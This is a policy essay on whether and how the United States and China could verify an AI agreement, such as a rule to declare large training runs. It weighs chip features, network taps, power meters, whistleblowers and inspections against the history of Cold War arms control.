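Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the meeting, he said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but he also described the pledge as covering only "major" operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese state news agency reported that Xi called for AI to stay under human control, but it mentioned no military agreement (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued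 efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Such a pledge would be very hard to check because outsiders can't tell whether an officer approved a drone's target.

On 28 July, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing the automation of AI development, as amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. An agreement to slow down would need checks, but the US and Chinese leaders have tariffs to settle first at their next meeting, in Miami in mid-December.

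### The case against a treaty

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) apply the handicap argument to AI in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies.

Dodge and Hochberg argue that American companies would more or less obey a treaty because American courts and agencies would hold them to it, while the Chinese Communist Party could make sure that nobody in China obeyed it. They believe Beijing favors AI arms control partly because it intends to cheat, and they compare this with German evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct in the Cold War. China is also behind in chips and in the strongest models, so a treaty that slowed everyone else would help it catch up.

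Dodge and Hochberg also think inspectors would find little to inspect. The same AI model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign without anything in the building changing. Countries compete over chip time, model weights, engineers and electricity, and they consider none of these "amenable to inspections or ceilings". According to a footnote, Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the part of the article that contains this argument, working from one author's conversation with it. Dodge and Hochberg want Washington to give up on treaties and deny China chips, chip-making tools, cloud access and talent for as long as it can. They cite estimates that American control over these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years.

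American law binds the government less tightly than Dodge and Hochberg assume. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that a treaty does not automatically become law that American courts can enforce, so Congress often has to pass a statute first. The statute that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. Presidents can also leave treaties, as Trump did with the INF Treaty in 2019. But these are public acts that a rival can respond to. Dodge and Hochberg's argument is stronger for secret cheating, since a Chinese leader who ordered it would have no opposition party or independent newspaper to worry about.

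Their claim about inspection is weaker, and it is hard to reconcile with their own proposal. Denying chips to China works only if somebody can find out how many chips China is getting. The example of the legal brief and the phishing campaign shows that a rule about how people use AI would be hard to inspect. A rule about training would be easier to inspect, because a large training run uses thousands of chips for months.

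### A rule to test

Suppose a treaty required both countries to declare every training run above 10^25 operations, the threshold Anthropic has recommended to American lawmakers. Public estimates put Moonshot's Kimi K3 well above that threshold and Meituan's LongCat roughly at it. The rule would slow nobody down, so it would not give China the chance to catch up that worries Dodge and Hochberg. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes much further and would halt dangerous advances in AI by restricting the scale of training and some kinds of research, under a coalition led by the United States and China. Its restrictions would need at least as much checking as a declaration rule.

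An H100 chip performs at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40 percent of that. A run at the threshold would therefore take:

10^25 ÷ (0.4 × 989 × 10^12) ≈ 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 290,000 chip-days

About 3,000 H100s could finish it in a little over three months. That is near the bottom of the range that Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) think inspectors could oversee, since *Verifying International Agreements on AI* deals only with thousands of chips running for several months.

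Inspectors would have to confirm that declared runs matched the developers' descriptions and rule out undeclared runs, whether in the spare capacity of a known data center or in an undisclosed one. Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification, and think each could be sufficient on its own if fully built. The table gives their view of how ready each layer is. The last column is an inference from the differences between the two countries.

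| Layer | Readiness | Likely imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Some in ordinary use, treaty versions unproven | Each side has to trust the other's chip makers |
| Network taps | Need design work and testing | American developers have more secrets at risk |
| Power meters and other sensors | Need research and testing | The larger American stock is harder to account for |
| Whistleblowers | Could start soon | More likely to expose American cheating |
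| Interviews | Could start soon | Chinese staff have more to fear from answering |
| National intelligence | In use | Mixed |

### Chips and devices

AI chips already have features that protect their owners from hackers. Secure boot stops a chip from starting up with unapproved software, and confidential computing shields data while the chip processes it and can certify which program is running. Under a treaty, the same features could record what each chip did. A computer could then compare the records with the declared training runs without showing anyone the model. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually leave less room for error than any other method.

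Using chips to verify an agreement would also require each country to trust the other's chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia said did not exist. American officials would have the same worry about Huawei, because a company that answers to Beijing could alter a chip in ways that are very hard to find. That worry would become more justified as Huawei's share of China's chips grows. Baker and colleagues suggest that leading chips incorporate security designs anyone can examine, and they propose research on scanning a finished chip to check that it matches its published design. New chips would take years to replace the millions already installed, and the installed chips might never be secure enough.

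Network taps avoid some of this problem. Chips training a model together have to exchange data constantly, so a tap on their connections could record the traffic, and a separate computer could check whether that traffic fits the declared job. Engineers could add some versions to existing data centers. Both governments could take the device apart before anyone installed it, and neither would need to rely on the other's chip industry.

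But the traffic reveals a great deal about the model, and the American side has more to lose from this because Anthropic and OpenAI keep their best weights secret, while Zhipu and Moonshot have published theirs. Baker and colleagues therefore propose analyzing sensitive data in "trusted clusters", small groups of computers that both countries physically secure. The main objection to such mutually vetted devices is that two intelligence services would have had months to study them, and one that found a flaw and kept quiet could steal models or hide a training run.

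A cruder check is to meter a data center's electricity, which indicates roughly how much computing its chips could have done. The owner would have to declare jobs that add up to that amount. To show that a declared job was real, the developer would save copies of the model during training. A trusted cluster would then repeat a few stretches of the training, chosen by the inspectors, to see whether each saved copy led to the next. The method still has unsolved problems, including how to recognize data designed to fool the repeat test.

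Even a 5 percent error in matching chips to declared jobs could hide a training run at the threshold. In a 100,000-chip data center, it would leave 5,000 chips unaccounted for, enough to complete such a run in about two months. American companies had about 14 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, compared with roughly 2 million in China, so the same error would leave 700,000 unaccounted for in the United States and 100,000 in China. By this measure, Chinese inspectors would have the harder job.

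Engineers still have to develop tamper-proof enclosures for the monitoring equipment. Until they do, the host could tamper with a meter between visits, because it still controls the building. An American company that tried this would depend on the silence of employees who could go to the authorities or a reporter. A Chinese company acting on government orders would have much less to fear from its staff.

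### Insiders and spies

The three methods that rely on people need little new technology, and the difference between an open and a closed society affects them most. Suppose 200 people know about a secret training run. If each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report is 87 percent (1 − 0.99^200). If each has a 0.1 percent chance, it falls to 18 percent. Nobody has measured either probability, but Chinese insiders risk so much more than American ones that the gap could easily be tenfold.

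Even the lower probability would give a 63 percent chance of exposure over five years, which might deter a government planning a long program. But Baker and colleagues are right that much depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. A government that chose 50 reliable people would be far less likely to be exposed than this calculation suggests.

A treaty could try to make whistleblowing more likely in China. Baker and colleagues recommend narrow, confidential channels that would let employees report violations without making trade secrets public, and they consider how to protect whistleblowers from the state. Another proposal is to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. But Beijing can stop them from leaving, and it has already restricted travel by some AI specialists and their relatives. Asylum would also give people who want to emigrate a reason to invent a violation.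 A standing American offer to resettle AI engineers would partly be recruitment, and Chinese officials would probably see it that way.

Interviews do not depend on anyone volunteering, because inspectors would pick the employees, question them separately and look for contradictions. In 2002 and 2003, United Nations inspectors in Iraq had the right to interview scientists in private or take them abroad with their families. Many scientists still insisted on having an Iraqi official in the room or a recording of the conversation. This looked suspicious, but after the invasion American searchers found no stockpiles of banned weapons. In a closed society, an innocent employee may be as afraid to speak freely as a guilty one.

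Interviews would have problems in the United States too, where employees could refuse to answer and companies would want their lawyers present. Better lie detection might make interviews more useful in both countries, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse it.

National intelligence agencies could start monitoring without a treaty. The United States spent more than $100 billion on intelligence in 2024, a figure it publishes, and has allies who share what they collect. China starts with far more public information about the United States than the United States has about China. Both would struggle to use what they found, because other countries may not believe a claimed violation without proof, and providing proof may expose the source.

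The US and China could support intelligence collection by repeating the SALT-era promise not to interfere with satellites. The rule would be easy to write and would treat both countries alike. But satellites can only help find a large data center; they can't show what its chips are doing. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to the six layers. Intercepted messages, hacking and human sources would reveal more, but neither government is likely to promise to tolerate them.

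### Data centers that nobody declared

A tap or a power meter can't help at a site the inspectors don't know about. The INF Treaty had this weakness, since its inspectors could visit only declared places. A hidden data center for a run at the 10^25 threshold could also be small. With the mix of Nvidia chips that Epoch AI assumes for OpenAI, computing equal to 3,000 H100s would need about three megawatts of power. With the Huawei chips it assumes at Horinger, the same computing would need about six megawatts, compared with the roughly 170 that the Horinger campus can use.

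Chip inventories are the method usually proposed for checking compliance. Each government would list its advanced chips and their locations. Inspectors would compare the lists with factory production and count the chips at a random sample of sites. The method suits AI because very few companies can make the chips. An inventory would work well for chips made after the agreement took effect, if inspectors could monitor the factories.

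The difficulty is accounting for chips that already exist. The number smuggled into China is uncertain by more than a million H100 equivalents, so a count could not reveal that 3,000 were missing. American records are better, but even a 99.9 percent complete inventory of 14 million would omit 14,000.

Raising the threshold would make the runs it covers harder to hide. A run of 10^27 operations would occupy 300,000 H100s for three months and need several hundred megawatts, which satellites would detect and power companies would notice. But a threshold that high would miss almost every model on the market, including most of the Claude models released in 2026. At a threshold low enough for a declaration rule to be useful, inspectors could not yet rule out a hidden site in either country.

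The closed side would have its clearest advantage in hiding data centers that the other side does not know about. Finding them depends heavily on insiders, local reporters, building permits and power company filings, and the United States has more of all of these. In known data centers, the devices would work much the same in both countries, and the American stock would be harder to account for. Dodge and Hochberg's objection therefore applies most strongly to small, secret, state-approved runs, and is much less convincing against a rule aimed at the largest projects.

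### What Beijing would probably fear

Chinese officials would have reasons of their own to think inspection favored the other side. A chip inventory would show how many advanced chips China had and how well its chip factories were performing. It would also have to include smuggled chips, and American prosecutors could use the serial numbers to trace the people who supplied them. Khrushchev may have turned down aerial photography because it would have shown how few bombers he had. A Chinese leader could similarly worry about showing Washington which shortages its export controls had caused.

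The United States also starts with commercial access that China lacks. American companies design many of the chips that Chinese firms use, run some of the foreign data centers they rent, and since November 2026 have had to report some of that business to the US government. Beijing may see its secrecy at home as the only thing that offsets this advantage. P. M. S. Blackett gave a similar explanation for the Soviet attitude to test-ban inspectors.

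The talks have not removed this suspicion. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said before the September summit that Washington wanted the meeting because it feared China was gaining the upper hand in AI, and they expected tighter American controls to follow. Those controls came three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, when the Commerce Department restricted China's rented computing.

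In return for an inventory, Washington could promise not to use the list to enforce export controls, though Congress might not go along. Baker and colleagues suggest a broader bargain, in which reliable checks on how buyers use exported chips would let the United States relax its bans on selling them. China would then gain computing power by accepting inspection. American policy was moving the other way in November, when Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 remained the best chip China could buy and that Chinese companies were ordering few of them.

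Some Chinese researchers are nevertheless willing to work on the problem. Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, twelve Chinese, American and European researchers published a paper in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They want to turn broad goals for AI into "concrete, checkable claims", as the declaration rule does, and they describe three ways to check them, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. They also consider how the two countries could develop verification technology that both trust. This would address the worst problem with taps and chip features, that each side would suspect anything the other had built alone. The researchers do not speak for their governments, and they acknowledge that some of the methods are far from ready.

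### Checks that reveal only compliance

Both countries would find inspection easier to accept if it revealed nothing except whether they were keeping the rule. Daley calls this property "filterability" in *Proving the Negative*. Arms control inspections have achieved it in simple cases, such as counting covered warheads under START.

To check the declaration rule, a trusted cluster could take in the chip records and the saved copies of a model and report only whether the declared runs accounted for all the computing. This would not reveal to Washington how efficient Huawei's chips were or to Beijing how Anthropic trained Claude. It would weaken the trade-off between transparency and security, which political scientists have modeled formally. It would also protect the open side's companies from theft and help the closed side accept inspectors.

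The main objection is that a bare "yes" may convince nobody. An American senator would have to believe that the software was sound, that the records were genuine and that the cluster had received all of them. A "no" would be worse, because the accused government would blame a malfunction, and settling the dispute would require opening the files the system was supposed to protect. Filtering also doesn't help with undeclared sites, which send the cluster no data.

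### Secret government projects

A rule that covered only companies would mean little, because either government could move a training run into a military or intelligence facility. Both have good reasons to want such facilities, and outsiders know even less about computing inside the Chinese military than about classified American work.

American openness is least useful for checking classified government projects. An engineer who told a foreign inspector about one could go to prison, so the chance of a report would be closer to the chance in China. Congressional committees might learn of the project, but only in secret, and they could not tell Beijing. China might reasonably doubt American declarations about government work for the same reasons Washington would doubt Chinese ones.

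One possible solution is to allow each country a fixed number of chips that nobody inspects. At the 10^25-operation threshold, 800 H100s could complete a run in a year, so an allowance large enough to be of much use to an intelligence agency would also be large enough to defeat the rule. At 10^27 operations, a run would take about 80,000 chips, which would leave room for a good deal of secret work. A treaty could therefore set a high threshold for everyone and exempt some government computing, or set a low one and put monitoring devices inside secret facilities, which neither military is likely to accept.

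### Trade penalties

Better checks would not answer Dodge and Hochberg's point about enforcement, because China could be caught violating the agreement and continue anyway. The legal scholar Peter Salib has proposed trade penalties as a remedy. If inspectors reported a violation, the injured country could raise tariffs or cut off exports on its own, whether or not the violator's courts punished anyone. The threat would work on both countries, since each buys goods from the other that it would not want to lose.

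Trade penalties have lost some of their force because the two governments already use them in other disputes, so another tariff over AI might look like more of the same. China can also retaliate. In 2025 its export controls on rare earths, metals that electronics and weapons makers need, helped it win a suspension of some American export restrictions. The penalties would also have to be large. A country that expected a decisive lead in AI would gladly give up the tariff cuts that the two governments have been negotiating, which cover about $30 billion of imports on each side.

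Penalties also need evidence, and each side would have a different kind. If an American company broke the rule, Beijing could point to a lawsuit, a Senate hearing or a newspaper story. If a Chinese company did, Washington would probably have to choose between revealing how it knew and asking other countries to take its word. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could let either side demand an inspection when it had doubts and treat the refusal itself as a breach. Washington could then act on a Chinese refusal without publishing its intelligence, but it would have to admit Chinese inspectors on the same terms.

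## What the cases have in common and where they differ

From Open Skies to the INF Treaty, American and Soviet negotiators kept arguing over how much inspectors could see before the host was worse off than with no treaty. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) turns that argument into a mathematical model to explain why governments spend so much on weapons when an agreement would save both sides money.

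### The least and the most a state can show

In the model, two states keep dividing up something they both want. One can try to arm in secret, and the other can try to catch it. A deal not to arm saves them the cost of weapons or war, but it lasts only if it meets two conditions. The first deters secret cheating:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here τ is the chance that monitors notice an attempt to arm, and λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in a given period. Making the attempt lowers the cheating state's payoff by k, and δ discounts payoffs that come a period later. S is the total the two states gain from the deal. W is the cheating state's expected payoff once it has the new weapons, and V is its expected payoff if the deal collapses first.

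The right side is the average profit from cheating. The left side is the most the cheater could lose, which is the whole gain from the deal multiplied by the chance that the cheating is discovered, either because monitors notice it or because the weapons appear.

The second condition keeps inspection safe enough for both states to stay in the deal:

1 + δA(τ) − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)U] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

A(τ) is what the monitoring state could get from a war or an arms race, using what its inspectors had learned. U is what the other state can expect with no deal. The left side adds what each could get by openly breaking the agreement, the monitoring state by attacking or building its own weapons, and the other state by throwing out the inspectors and then arming. The right side is the value of everything they have to divide, now and later. If the left side is bigger, no division can satisfy both.

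A(τ) rises as inspectors learn more, so the second condition sets a maximum for τ, while the first sets a minimum:

τ_min ≤ τ ≤ τ_max

When the minimum is above the maximum, no deal with inspectors is possible. If a state's own satellites and spies already provide the minimum, the two states don't need inspectors, and the maximum doesn't matter.

Surprisingly, the model shows that if inspection revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With good enough monitoring, a state that cheated would be seen arming, just as it would be without a deal, so neither state would risk anything by signing. This is the formal case for the "filterable" checks that Daley wants for AI.

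A closed state has trouble with both limits. Outsiders know little about it to begin with, so inspectors have to supply more of the τ that the deal requires, and each visit is likely to reveal other things the government wants to hide. Coe and Vaynman infer that two open rivals should reach agreements more easily than other pairs, but leave the prediction for others to test. A closed government may also worry that transparency will weaken its hold on power. Princeton SPIA's *Information, Democracy, and Autocracy* describes research finding that transparency makes democracies more stable but may make autocracies less so. The INF Treaty showed, though, that a closed government can admit inspectors without opening up to its own public.

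Coe and Vaynman assume that monitors may miss cheating but never raise a false alarm. They say a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results, but a high rate would make deals harder because a state that kept its word might still be punished. False alarms were a large part of the problem in the test-ban talks because earthquakes looked like explosions.

### What the historical evidence shows

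Coe and Vaynman tested the model on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. These arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding the programs also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were big enough to conceal weapons work. Inspectors could not rule out cheating without learning how to reach him. He had reason to fear this, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and was helping his opponents. Many American officials took his resistance as a sign that he still had the weapons.

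Between the wars, the major powers limited battleships without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and usually stood in the open. They could not agree on limits for aircraft or armies. Britain was an open society, but it refused the inspections that such limits would have required because they would have revealed that its stocks of war material were dangerously low, a shortage one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". France would then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

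The United States also protected its secrets, as an appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* documents. In a 1951 estimate, the CIA expected Washington to learn more than Moscow about general conditions in the other country, but thought Moscow would "gain heavily" from inspecting atomic research. It recommended limiting what inspectors could see. In the 1990s the United States rejected routine inspections under the biological weapons convention, mainly to protect its biodefense work, even though it knew by then about the huge Soviet program.

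Soviet leaders changed their estimate of the risk of inspection although their weapons had not changed. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the chief of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, warned that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganized the Soviet divisions were. The politicians outvoted him because they had decided that these secrets were embarrassing to the military but not dangerous to the country. Shevardnadze later wrote that opposition to inspection had mostly been an effort to hide "our weaknesses and inadequacies".

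This evidence shows that the trade-off was common and that officials took it seriously. It shows less clearly that the trade-off decided the outcome, because Coe and Vaynman judge its severity largely from what officials said, and a government with some other reason to refuse inspectors can always cite spying. The test-ban dispute fits the model only if Soviet leaders greatly overrated the danger or cared about secrecy for its own sake, since seven visits a year would have exposed very little of the Soviet Union.

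Coe and Vaynman also think domestic politics mattered less than earlier scholars believed. They argue that if more access had been safe, negotiators could have given the most skeptical senators the monitoring they wanted. This argument applies to senators who doubted the monitoring, but not to those who opposed the treaty itself.

### An illustration with invented numbers

A much simpler calculation shows what unequal disclosure does to a treaty. Let p be the chance of detection, g the gain from cheating that goes unnoticed and L the loss if the other side catches it. Cheating does not pay if:

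pL ≥ (1 − p)g

When the gain and the loss are equal, p must reach 0.5. Suppose newspapers, budgets and whistleblowers would reveal cheating by the open state 60 percent of the time, and cheating by the closed state only 10 percent of the time. The open state then needs no inspection at all. If inspections and ordinary disclosure work independently, and q is the chance that inspectors catch the closed state, then:

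1 − (1 − 0.1)(1 − q) ≥ 0.5, so q ≥ 0.44

If both states accept inspections that catch cheating 44 percent of the time, the closed state has about a 78 percent chance of detecting a violation by the open state, but the open state has only a 50 percent chance of detecting one by the closed state. Identical rules therefore give the two states unequal assurance, which is the Heritage Foundation's complaint. But the open state's promise is also easier to believe, because everyone can see that it would probably get caught if it cheated. It should be able to ask for something in return, such as more inspections of the closed state.

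The advantage shrinks as the temptation grows:

| Gain from cheating, compared with the loss | Detection needed | Inspections needed in the open state | Inspections needed in the closed state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | None | 44% |
| 3 times as large | 75% | 38% | 72% |
| 9 times as large | 90% | 75% | 89% |

The last two columns give the share of violations that inspectors alone would have to catch. When the gain from a successful violation is nine times the loss from getting caught, both states need very thorough inspection, and the open state's newspapers make little difference.

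The assumption of independence probably makes the inspectors seem more effective than they are. A government that can keep a program out of the press can often hide it from inspectors too, so the closed state would need more than 44 percent. The 60 percent figure applies only to ordinary programs, not classified ones.

### Telling military from civilian use

How much access inspectors need also depends on what they are looking for. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied 24 weapon technologies, which gave 29 cases because some changed over time. They asked whether an observer can tell each technology's military use from its civilian use, which affects how closely inspectors have to look. They also asked how widely the armed forces and the economy use it, which affects how much else inspectors will see.

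| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Missiles in silos: agreements with several kinds of checks | Warships, aircraft, artillery: agreements that rely on outside monitoring or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites, modern biotechnology: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last group a "dead zone". The one exception is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons three times between 1978 and 1989 and failed to agree each time. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the American space shuttle on the list of banned weapons. In this case the open society found inspection too dangerous. The Reagan administration told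 Congress in 1984 that inspections might help, but that the information they disclosed could create an "unacceptable risk".

Missiles had also been hard to tell apart from space rockets. In 1964 the two governments discussed a freeze on missiles but could not agree on verification. American intelligence had already found the main Soviet launch sites, but the space program and the military used the same boosters and pads. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open pads. Vaynman and Volpe think this difference made SALT possible. In the earlier article, Coe and Vaynman credited better satellites, and they noted that a freeze in 1964 would also have left Moscow behind in numbers. All three conditions changed within a few years, so comparing the two negotiations cannot show which mattered most.

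### Noise

The 60 percent in the illustration depends on the closed side reading its newspapers correctly. In 1999 the political scientists Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord published a study of seven crises between 1812 and 1969 in which neither side wanted war. Four ended in war anyway. According to *Too Much Information*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of the study, openness often made things worse.

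Before the war of June 1967, Egyptian president Gamal Abdel Nasser could follow Israel's public arguments in detail. The press emphasized the most warlike statements but also reported that Israelis were divided, and Nasser concluded that he could safely prolong the crisis. He had so much material that he could find support for whatever he already believed. According to Lord's *Fewer Secrets, Fewer Wars?*, Saddam Hussein similarly saw weak support in Congress for a war over Kuwait and decided that Americans were unwilling to fight one. In 1898, Britain and France nearly fought over the upper Nile while each country's papers played up the other's threats, but their leaders kept talking in secret, and France backed down.

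Finel and Lord studied only crises, so they could not count the disputes that openness kept from becoming crises. Lord thinks transparency is good on balance. *The Limits of Transparency*, a Federation of American Scientists comment on her later book, calls the harm from too much transparency "still a rather hypothetical problem".

Newspapers are only one source of noise. *Lost in Transmission* (Casler and Jost 2025) uses India's dealings with China in 1962 and Pakistan in 1965 to show how a government's own institutions can garble its messages. Khrushchev's apparent misunderstanding about the number of test-ban inspections came from conversations rather than the press. Intelligence, the media, official statements and lobbies all compete for attention and authority (IGCC 2011).

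Noise interferes more with judging intentions than with counting weapons. In 1951 the Yale academics could locate army units, but the companion study of intentions failed. Under a treaty, though, an open society would also produce more false alarms. A rival could take a mistaken newspaper story or an exaggerated lawsuit as proof of cheating. Coe and Vaynman leave this kind of error out of their model. A private commission like the one set up under SALT would let the accused government answer the charge before it became a public quarrel.

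### The cases side by side

| Case | What the open side disclosed | What the closed side hid | What narrowed the gap | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Skies, 1955 | Aerial photographs and airfield diagrams | How few bombers and missiles it had | U-2 flights, then satellites | Moscow in secrecy, Washington in missiles bought against an imaginary gap |
| Test ban, 1958–63 | Its disagreements over how many inspections to demand | Its plan to resume testing, and what caused its tremors | Better seismometers, but no agreed quota | Both, since underground testing went on |
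| SALT, 1969–79 | Figures for both sides' forces | Missile numbers and test data | Satellites, counting rules and a data exchange | Moscow in secrecy, Washington by showing what its intelligence could see |
| Technology collection, 1970s–80s | Research reports and aircraft plans | The orders and budgets behind the collecting | Vetrov's documents | Western companies in lost designs, Moscow in expelled officers |
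| INF and START, 1987–91 | Its internal arguments about inspection | The number and location of its SS-20s | Gorbachev's decision, then data exchange and inspection quotas | Mostly Moscow, which destroyed more INF missiles |
| AI compute, 2025–26 | Chip sales, spending and building permits | Smuggled chips and Huawei's output | Customs records, satellites and foreign suppliers' accounts | Mostly Chinese companies, in secrecy |
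| AI models, 2025–26 | Safety tests, but seldom weights | Safety tests and unreleased models, but often not weights | Published weights and a few leaks | Chinese developers, who gave their models away |

In the first three cases, monitoring relied mostly on sensors outside the closed country, which did not need its permission. Negotiators then chose limits those sensors could verify, banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere but not underground and counting launchers instead of missiles. A closed government opened its weapons sites to a rival's inspectors in only one case, which took a leader who wanted a treaty badly enough to overrule his officers. In these cases, American openness alone never persuaded the other side to open up, though Bohr had hoped it would.

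Secrecy also harmed the side that kept it, as in the missile gap and the SALT talks. But five of the seven cases involve the same two governments, and the largest opening depended on one man, so the cases are weak evidence for predicting what Beijing would do.

The AI cases differ from the missile cases most in who holds the secrets. The Soviet and American governments owned their missiles and could decide to show them. Companies own the strongest American AI models and the Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, so a government that signed an AI agreement would be promising access to property it does not own.

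### Where AI resembles missile silos

Large data centers and missile silos both stay in one place and take a long time to build, and satellites can find them. Agreements about silos worked because countries could verify compliance mostly by counting them. Countries would learn less from counting data centers because, as Daley points out, the same chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs.

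Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect AI to fall in the dead zone, and they call the obstacles to controlling it "insurmountable". This is a forecast, not a finding. They left out technologies that only support or improve other weapons, which include much of military AI. They also had in mind limits on military uses, which would require inspectors to examine the software itself.

A rule that covered every large training run, whatever its purpose, would avoid that difficulty. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar possibility for the 1930s. The powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, which would have removed the need to tell truck factories from tank factories, but the cost to the economy would have been absurd. A rule that only required governments to declare their training runs would cost far less because it would forbid nothing. It would make AI compute more like the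 warships and aircraft in Vaynman and Volpe's table, for which outside monitoring and restricted inspections have sometimes been enough.

Inspectors could still learn too much. Daley warns that even a series of bare compliance reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that a rival could store the reports and analyze them later with better AI. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis raises τ, the chance of catching a cheat, but it also raises A(τ), the monitor's advantage in a conflict. AI analysis may therefore make any access more dangerous to grant, whereas satellites improved SALT monitoring without giving anyone new access.

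Time also matters more in monitoring AI training than it did with missile silos. A government that found an extra silo under construction had months to object before the silo held a missile. A training run may last about three months, and afterward the developer can copy the model in secret. Daley notes that discovering a run at that point provides information but no warning. Monitors may also need to count something different. A silo holds one missile, but better algorithms can get more out of the same chips, and some models improve with more computing after training. A limit on training would miss those gains.

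The cases may differ most in how much a side could gain by cheating. By the 1970s the superpowers had so many missiles that a few dozen hidden ones would hardly have changed the balance. If either government believes that a lead in AI could be decisive, the bottom row of the illustration applies. Inspectors would then have to catch 75 percent of American violations and 89 percent of Chinese ones, which nobody can yet do for AI.

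Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states facing such obstacles should regulate how they use a technology rather than who possesses it. Other states could then watch for the effects, but they could respond only after the damage was done. This approach would suit a ban on using AI to attack power grids, since a blackout is hard to miss.
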